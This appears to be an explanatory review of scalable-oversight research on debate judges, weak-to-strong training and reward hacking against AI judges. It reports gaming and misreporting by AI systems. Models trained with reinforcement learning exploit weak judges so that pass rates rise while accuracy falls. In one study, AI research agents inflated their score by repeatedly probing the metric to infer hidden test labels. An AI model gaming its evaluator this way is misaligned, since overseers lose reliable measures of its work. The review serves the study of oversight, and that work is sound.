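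Sometimes the decisive fact is missing from the task description. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found problems in the descriptions or tests of 646. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test.

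Earlier experiments on the uncorrected tasks had made debate look harmful. After a debate, judges approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to the faulty tasks. A persuasive debate can therefore magnify the effect of errors in the answer key.

### A stronger judge on the same code debates

In a follow-up, Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-122B code debates to a second judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself. Because the debates stayed the same, the follow-up directly compares a weaker judge with a stronger one.

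| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Judge gap | Judge gap, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 | 14.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 | 11.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Answer and critic's first statement | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.4 points | −0.8 points |

The larger judge was clearly better on its own, but the critic almost eliminated its lead. Debate therefore helped the larger judge much less, raising its score over consultancy by 3.3 points, compared with 14.0 for the smaller judge.

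Most of the original 14-point gap came from the prompt, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. Removing these and similar instructions raised the smaller judge's score on answers alone from 0.661 to 0.746, while the larger judge's score fell from 0.801 to 0.788. Under the original prompt, the smaller judge had been inventing counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and rejecting correct programs because of them. A gap between judges measured with a single prompt may therefore reflect how well each judge handles the instructions more than how well it evaluates the answers.

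A simpler prompt isn't always better, though. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores by 2.4 to 6.9 points under every procedure. Part of that loss came from verdicts in the wrong format, apparently because the deleted instructions had also helped the model structure its replies.

The near-tie after debate does not prove that the smaller judge had become as capable as the larger one. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within 3 points of the critic. Here the critic and the larger judge were both Qwen3.5-122B, so the smaller judge was getting advice from a copy of the larger one. Comparing the two judges only on answers that the critic got wrong would show whether the larger one still had an advantage.

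### Why people gained from debate and some models did not

Carro and colleagues asked people and models to judge their pairs of true and false statements about little-known technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

For a judge who doesn't know the subject, such a debate resembles a hidden-text experiment. For example, one pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and a debater who mentions that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 may be telling the judge something new. But unlike the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, this judge has no software to confirm that a claim is genuine.

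Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 people in consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The main debate group started unusually low, and its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. If all 92 people had chosen their answers by tossing a coin, they would have scored at least that well about one time in eleven. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Including their answers from before the discussion brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This reduces the average gain from 16 points to about 10, but the final score is clearly above chance.

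Models had mixed results after debate. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068), but its fall after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, was significant (p = 0.041). Three other proprietary models showed no significant change. Three small open models lost 10 to 25 points, but only the largest loss, by Gemma-3-4B, was significant.

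It is easier to see what happened by counting how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 of 92 | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 53 of 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 168 of 198 | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 179 of 198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 162 of 190 | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 150 of 190 |

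People who began with the wrong answer were much more likely to switch than people who began with the right one, so the debates did more than unsettle everyone equally.

**High starting scores** explain part of the contrast between people and Claude. Let s be the share of answers that are right at the start, l the share of right answers that judges abandon, and c the share of wrong answers that they correct. Accuracy after debate is

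s(1 − l) + (1 − s)c.

People and Claude switched away from right answers at nearly the same rate, but Claude started with many more right answers. If people had started at 85.3% accuracy and switched at the rates in the table, they would have fallen to about 81.5%. At those rates, debate raises a judge's accuracy if it starts below 77% and lowers it if it starts above.

This is only an illustration, since people who knew the subject well would probably hold on to right answers more firmly. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 gained while Claude lost, because the two models started level. The small open models' scores fell even though they started at 68% to 74%, which left plenty of room to improve.

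**Balanced beliefs** are another possible explanation, since about half of the people began with a false general belief. To imitate this in models, Carro and colleagues ran each debate twice, once with a judge instructed to hold a true general belief and once with a judge instructed to hold a false one. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to 50–54%.

| Judge with assigned beliefs | Before debate | After debate |
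|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained significantly. If balanced beliefs alone explained why people benefited, all five models should have gained. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it had been assigned the false belief.

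However, a belief assigned to a model is a poor copy of a human one. The model was told to answer from a given point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons, so a model that stuck to the false belief may have been playing its part. Before the debate, the models were also far more confident than the people, at 82 to 96 out of 100 compared with 58.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability to learn much, and the small open models may be too weak to follow the arguments. But GPT-5.2 also had a high starting score and still gained from debate. People gained too, though the gap between them and the debaters was probably the largest. The experiment always used the same debaters, so the gap changed only when the judge changed.

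The order of the arguments offers a more specific explanation for the small models' results. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both judges favoured the argument they read first, which has little to do with missing facts or difficult reasoning. In a test with assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference.

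Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information and least when a judge must revise an existing belief. This fits the comparison between people and models fairly well. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had less to learn from the debates. It fits the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude less well, because they started with about the same knowledge. GPT-5.2 may be better at recognising bad arguments against facts it has already learned.

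### Judge gaps before and after debate

The experiments by Parrish and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues compare procedures, so they show whether debate helps a judge but not how far apart two judges are. Kenton and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues in their follow-up gave several judges the same questions, so we can compare the gap between unaided judges with the gap that remains after debate.

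Debate can narrow or widen the gap between two judges. Qwen3.5-122B led Qwen3.5-35B by 14 points unaided and by almost nothing after debate. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by less than half a point unaided and by 11.5 points after debate. A developer who had tested those two only unaided would have expected them to judge debates equally well.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives another comparison, using expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Two AI consultants disagreed on each question, and exactly one was right. In disagreement resolution, the consultants look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either can adopt the other's answer. The table gives the accuracy of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and then Gemma-3-4B.

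| Consultants and questions | Unaided | After debate | After resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA | 24.6% / 26.2% | 63.9% / 50.0% | 67.5% / 65.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, SuperGPQA | 18.3% / 14.4% | 68.3% / 52.0% | 64.7% / 64.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Last Exam | 11.4% / 20.5% | 34.7% / 44.3% | 38.6% / 37.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, GPQA | 22.8% / 22.8% | 69.2% / 46.8% | 77.2% / 74.3% |
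| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, SuperGPQA | 18.1% / 18.1% | 41.7% / 46.2% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, Last Exam | 17.5% / 20.0% | 32.6% / 41.3% | 58.8% / 62.5% |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B differed by an average of about 3 points unaided, 13 after debate and 2 after resolution, regardless of which was ahead. Both judges scored so low unaided that those scores could hardly have separated them. Debate gave them something to evaluate, and GPT-4o-mini led by 14 to 22 points after debate on three of the six sets. Gemma-3-4B led by 4 to 10 points on the other three, but those sets have only 72 to 88 questions each, so its leads could be luck.

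The judges tied after resolution because they had almost nothing left to decide. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* therefore describes the procedure as largely insensitive to the judge. The procedure's accuracy depends on the consultants, and the paper assumes they are honest.

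Averaged over all the sets, accuracy was 62.1% with resolution and 49.2% with debate. Since one of the two consultants was always right, picking one at random would have scored 50%. Always trusting the better consultant would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than resolution, though a judge wouldn't know beforehand which consultant that was.

Resolution may get more right answers from honest consultants, but it is a poor test of whether a judge can oversee them. The consultants settled on a wrong answer in roughly four cases out of ten, and a judge who nearly always accepts what they agree on will approve nearly all of those answers. A better test would include consultants who agree on a wrong answer through flawed reasoning that a careful judge could catch.

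## Training on a weak judge's labels: what weak-to-strong results show

A developer with only a weak judge may still be able to train a good model on its verdicts. The model might copy the judge's mistakes, or it might learn the task well enough to avoid many of them. When a strong model trained on a weak model's labels outperforms the weak model, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

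Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard procedure at OpenAI:

1. Train a small model on half of the data, using the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half.
3. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.
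5. Test all three models on new questions with a true answer key.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

PGR is 0% if the student matches its supervisor, 100% if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. In many of these experiments, the models judge whether an answer is right, so the denominator is a judge gap.

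### Why PGR needs a wide gap

If the weak supervisor scores nearly as well as the strong ceiling, a tiny error in the student's score can change PGR completely.

| Weak supervisor | Strong ceiling | Student | PGR | PGR if the student's score is off by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 71% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 45% to 55% |

Errors of one point are common, since an accuracy near 70% measured on 2,000 test questions has a standard error of about one point. Even if the other two scores were exact, reducing the standard error of PGR to 5 percentage points would take about 1,600 questions with the 20-point gap and 200,000 with the 2-point gap.

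*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on Amazon reviews in which the weak supervisor scored 67.7% and the ceiling was 69.4%. Standard training brought the student to 68.6%, a gain of less than a point but a PGR of 53%. Another method left the student 4.5 points below its supervisor, for a PGR of −263%. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling had been 20 points, the same loss would have given a PGR of −22%.

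PGR can also rank the less accurate of two students higher. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, an old vision model with an accuracy of 56.6% supervised two stronger ones. One student beat it by 4.1 points and had a PGR of 58%. The other beat it by 7.6 points but had a PGR of 42%, because its ceiling was much higher. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy and the student's ceiling.

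### The results from 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took millions of times more computing power to train than the smallest. They tested three kinds of task, including reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred.

| Task | PGR with standard training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
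| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were close in size | PGR fell |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stayed low |

On the chess puzzles, the students' accuracy levelled off as model size increased, while the ceiling kept rising. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model did before training on the labels. PGR doesn't show this, because its baseline is the weak supervisor rather than the student before that training.

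Burns and colleagues improved the language results by training the student partly on its own verdicts. The student's target became

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict,

where α rose to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, but the student thinks it is right. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training mostly reinforces the student's view. For the largest student and the weakest supervisor, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less when the two models were close in size, and sometimes did harm.

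### Why recovery differed between tasks

One explanation is that the strong model already knows how to do some tasks, and the labels only have to show it which task the developer wants. After seeing just five examples, the largest models could do many of the language tasks almost as well as they could after full training. For the preference task, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the chatbot replies, without the preference labels. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 percentage points, although some of the replies may have come from stronger models and passed on some of those models' ability.

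*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), one of several theoretical papers on this idea, analyses mathematically how weak labels could bring out features that a strong model has already learned. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines what pretraining contributes.

Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models had also seen many chess games in pretraining. Larger models solved more puzzles without any further training, yet they recovered less of the gap. The chess task also differed in format, since the student had to produce the best move and each label gave only the one move the supervisor would have played.

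Recovery also depends on whether the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor mislabels questions at random, most labels on similar questions are still right, so a student that learns the general pattern will avoid the errors. But if the supervisor always mislabels long questions, the student can learn to mislabel them too.

To test this, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error, such as random errors or errors on the longest questions. PGR varied widely between the sets. In an extreme version, they added the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question, so the student could copy it. PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with standard training, and from about 80% to 5% when the student also trained on its own verdicts.

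In the ordinary experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did on all three kinds of task, so copying doesn't explain why PGR fell with student size on the chess puzzles. Copying may matter more when people supply the labels, because models learn a great deal about how people think from human writing. A future model might predict human errors much more easily than these students predicted a smaller model's errors.

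Raters often disagree about chatbot replies, but random errors in the test labels are unlikely to explain the poor results there. These errors make PGR less precise, but they don't lower it on average, because they shrink its numerator and denominator by the same factor. Suppose the true accuracies are 65% for the supervisor, 66% for the student and 75% for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 10%. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracies are 59%, 59.6% and 65%, and PGR is still 10%.

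Raters' systematic preferences could put a student trained on weak labels at a disadvantage. If raters at one company favour a particular style, a model trained on their labels will learn that style, but the student may have no way to infer it. Burns and colleagues did not test this and leave open why results differ between tasks.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A student can beat its supervisor only on questions where the two disagree. On yes-or-no questions, let d be the share on which they disagree and q the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. The student's accuracy then exceeds the supervisor's by d(2q − 1). For example, a student that disagrees with its supervisor on 15% of questions, and is right in five out of six of those disagreements, is more accurate by 10 percentage points.

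Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether the similarity of two models before training predicts how much the student will gain. Their measure compares how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance. In its simplest form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

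where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of questions. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues found that across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student weakened it to −0.35, though it remained significant.

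| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46% with the usual ceiling and 33% with the higher one. The usual ceiling is too low because the weak supervisor gets some questions right that the strong model misses even after training on true labels. Students trained on weak labels got 42.2% of those questions right. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it may be chance, because two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. Training a second strong model on true labels would show how much of the 42.2% is due to chance.

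Similarity between models also distorts evaluation. When Qwen2.5-72B graded responses without an answer key, it accepted 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy.

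The best judge available is not always the best source of training labels. Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike. A stronger AI supervisor will usually give fewer wrong labels, but a strong student may be more likely to share the errors that remain.

### Training only on easy questions

Another way to avoid bad labels is to train only on questions that the weak judge can answer. Weak and strong judges often do equally well on easy questions, so a weak judge's labels for them could be as good as an expert's. The student would then have to generalize to harder questions.

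Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with true labels on both easy and hard questions. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

All three scores come from the same strong model on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" are its scores after training on easy or hard questions, and "untrained" is its score with no training examples. Unlike PGR, this measure shows whether training improved the strong model, but it is just as unstable when the denominator is small.

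SGR was usually between 70% and 100% across four sets of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. Even ten easy examples in the prompt could be enough. On university science questions, examples from 8th-grade science tests recovered 74% of the gap and those from 3rd-grade tests recovered 57%.

Easy questions could also be the better choice. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, training on easy ones usually gave better results on hard tests for the same money. The same was true on university science questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining, which would make easy examples look more useful than they are.

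Later work has weakened the general claim. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used item response theory to estimate difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. Across six datasets, training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty. Hase and colleagues had found that different measures of difficulty often disagreed. They mostly used human measures such as school grade, which can rank a university question as hard even when it is easy for a model trained on the textbook.

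Burns and colleagues had already seen signs of this limit in their chess experiments. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

The training method also matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on small graph problems improved on larger ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the given answers. Most weak-to-strong experiments use some form of supervised fine-tuning, so they may understate how much models can learn from easy questions.

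### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Developers can often afford some expert labels, so they must decide how to divide their budget between expert and weak labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced good labels at $1 each and weak labels at 10 cents. These prices are notional, and real expert labels may cost far more. They trained Llama-3 8B on labels from a much smaller model and then on good labels, varying the number of each. The table shows the best mix at each budget, averaged over three language tasks.

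| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, a model learns less from a few dozen good labels than from several hundred weak ones. As the budget grows, extra weak labels add less and less, and good labels become worth their price. At intermediate budgets, a mixture works best, because the model learns the general task from the weak labels and the good ones are used to correct what it learned.

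Larger models needed fewer good labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on MMLU with about ten, so weak labels had nothing to add. For a capable model on a familiar task, hiring an expert for an hour may be better than collecting thousands of verdicts from a weak judge, as long as experts can answer the questions.

Mallen and Belrose also tried a version of the method in which the student trains partly on its own verdicts, but found no clear benefit. Burns and colleagues had found large gains from this only for large students, so the best-known improvement from 2023 may not carry over to smaller models.

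### When the supervisor meets unfamiliar cases

In the original experiments, the weak supervisor labelled questions like those it had trained on. Jeon and colleagues point out that human experts often have to judge less familiar cases, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine.

They imitated this by training the supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. On three other image datasets with more natural changes, such as pictures from new hospitals or camera locations, standard training barely helped. The student averaged 46.8%, compared with 45.6% for the supervisor and 81.2% for the ceiling. On familiar images, a similar pair of models had recovered more than half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

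Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains only on examples they all label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as it continues to train. With three supervisors, average accuracy on the unfamiliar images was 51.5%, compared with 49.7% when all three had equal weight. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement because PGR rose from 10.4% to 16.1%, but accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

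RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no answer key. A similar method might help identify the strongest of several human judges on questions without a key. However, most of these supervisors were copies of one model that differed only in their random starting points. If most of the human judges shared a misconception, training the student first on the cases they agree on could teach it that misconception.

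### AI agents and training without a supervisor

By 2026, AI agents were developing weak-to-strong methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one on preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 97%. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

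So the low recovery that Burns and colleagues found on preferences is not a fixed limit for tasks of this kind. But 97% probably overstates how well the new method would do on fresh data. Although the agents couldn't see the test labels, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and learned the correct label from whether PGR rose or fell.

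Tests on other tasks are more informative. The best method also worked for checking mathematical answers and code, with only its settings changed. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could be due to chance.

The method they tried in production, which had reached a PGR of 78% with the small models, combines the weak label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the supervisor prefers B and is right 60% of the time on similar pairs. The odds for A are (0.7 × 0.4) to (0.3 × 0.6), which gives A a probability of about 61%, so the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model had given A only 52%, the combined probability would be 42%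 and the supervisor's label would stand. In the production test, the strong model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect this was because they asked the model for a one-word choice without letting it reason first.

Some methods use no supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model trains on labels it generated itself, chosen to be consistent with one another. On three tasks, including judging mathematical solutions and chatbot replies, this worked as well as training on the true labels and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The same method produced a reward model for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

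This makes a high PGR harder to interpret. If a student can do as well with its own labels, we can't infer much about the quality of the supervisor's labels from its success. Researchers could check by training another copy of the student without the weak labels and attributing only the difference in performance to those labels.

### What a high PGR shows about a weak judge

Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student reaches 90%. If a developer graded the student against the supervisor's verdicts, and the two models' errors were unrelated, the student would score only 66%. A student that copied every verdict would score 100%, despite being right only 70% of the time. The supervisor's labels can therefore be good enough to train a better student without being good enough to identify it.

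Burns and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when deciding how long to train. On the language tasks, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to learn their supervisors' errors. The weak labels were not a reliable way to pick the best version of a student. Stopping when the student did best on the true labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than stopping when it did best on the weak labels.

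A high performance gap recovered (PGR) shows that poor labels can be enough for training even where the weak judge could not evaluate the result. It doesn't show that the weak judge is nearly as good as a strong one. At a PGR of 100%, a student trained on weak labels performs as well as one trained on true labels, but the judge that supplied the weak labels may still be 20 points behind both.

Calculating PGR requires true labels, so, like sandwiching, it works only on questions that someone can answer. Most of these experiments also fixed the labels before training, so the student could not try different answers and learn which mistakes the judge would reward.

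## Gaps that appear only when a model is trained against the judge

In reinforcement learning, unlike in training on fixed labels, the judge scores answers that the model writes itself. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises this way without its work improving.

Two judges can therefore get nearly the same score on a fixed test but perform very differently during training. Suppose judges A and B both accept 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but A accepts every answer with one particular flaw, while B treats that flaw like any other mistake. At the start, the flaw occurs in one wrong answer out of 200, so A accepts 10.45% of wrong answers and B accepts 10%. Few tests are large enough to detect that difference. If training against A raises the flaw's share of wrong answers to 90%,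 A will accept 91% of them, while B would still accept only 10% of the same answers.

### False positives and AUC

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. A judge can lower it just by being stricter, but it then rejects more right answers too. AUC ("area under the curve") avoids this problem by using the judge's scores instead of its verdicts. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, AUC is the chance that the judge gives the right one the higher score. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a judge that always scores right answers above wrong ones. Both measures depend on the answers as well as the judge, so both can get worse while the judge stays the same.

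The false positive rate also determines how far a judge can overstate a model's ability. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, f the judge's false positive rate, and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's pass rate then exceeds the model's accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

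Since f cannot exceed 1, the overstatement cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason before answering, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the overstatement after training was only about 9 points.

### Two small models and their judges

In Zhou's main experiment, the model judged itself. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate judges of several sizes, so the judges can be compared. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. Before training, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of right answers, and did not change it afterwards.

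The table shows the results for the 0.5B model, which started with an accuracy of 33%.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
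| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The 3B and 7B Qwen judges look fairly close before a model is trained against them, with AUCs of 0.844 and 0.885. Their false positive rates differ by about 10 points at the start of training and by 39 points late in training. Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

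AUC was a useful but inexact guide. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B accepted nearly the same share of wrong answers before training, but differed by 13 points afterwards.

Wang also trained both models with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the 0.5B model's gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance. The 7B judge may therefore not be the reason the smaller model failed to improve. But the judge probably did cause the falls to 2% and 9%, because the same model stayed at about 32% when training rewarded true answers.

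### Judge quality or the judge-model gap

These differences in how badly models exploit their judges may come from the judge's own quality or from the gap in ability between judge and model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take the second view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model. The Elo model of Engels and colleagues also makes oversight depend on the difference in ability.

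Wang measures the depth of exploitation as the rise in the false positive rate divided by the largest possible rise. For the 0.5B model, depth was 82% with the 3B Qwen judge and 37% with the 7B one. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, depth correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better judges tended to be exploited less. The correlation between depth and the judge-model gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be due to chance.

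To calculate that gap, Wang used

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(model's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).

By this measure, the 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B model (2.40) than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model (1.49). The larger advantage did not make the 3B judge last longer. Its depth typically reached 50% after 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. In a second comparison of this kind, the pairing with the larger gap took 19 steps and the other took 37.

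Even so, the 12 pairings could not formally separate the two explanations. For any one model, the gap is the judge's logit AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Separating the explanations requires comparing different models, and Wang had only two and paired four judges with both. The gap explanation predicts that the larger model would exploit those judges more deeply. The larger model did not do so consistently, but both models were weak at the task.

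The experiment also provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the model, which is the case that matters most for oversight. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the model's 61%. All the models and judges were far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and a more capable model may find errors that these models could not.

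Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model then exploited the judge faster. But this also worsened the judge-model gap, so the result fits both explanations.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether debate could protect a judge during training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

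In ordinary training, the judge read only the model's solution. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with ordinary training, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the true answers, a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). The estimate is imprecise because that gap was less than 5 points.

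The larger difference came after the peak. Under ordinary training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. With a critic, accuracy and the judge's performance held up much longer. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the peak has passed. Some of the improvement may reflect slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

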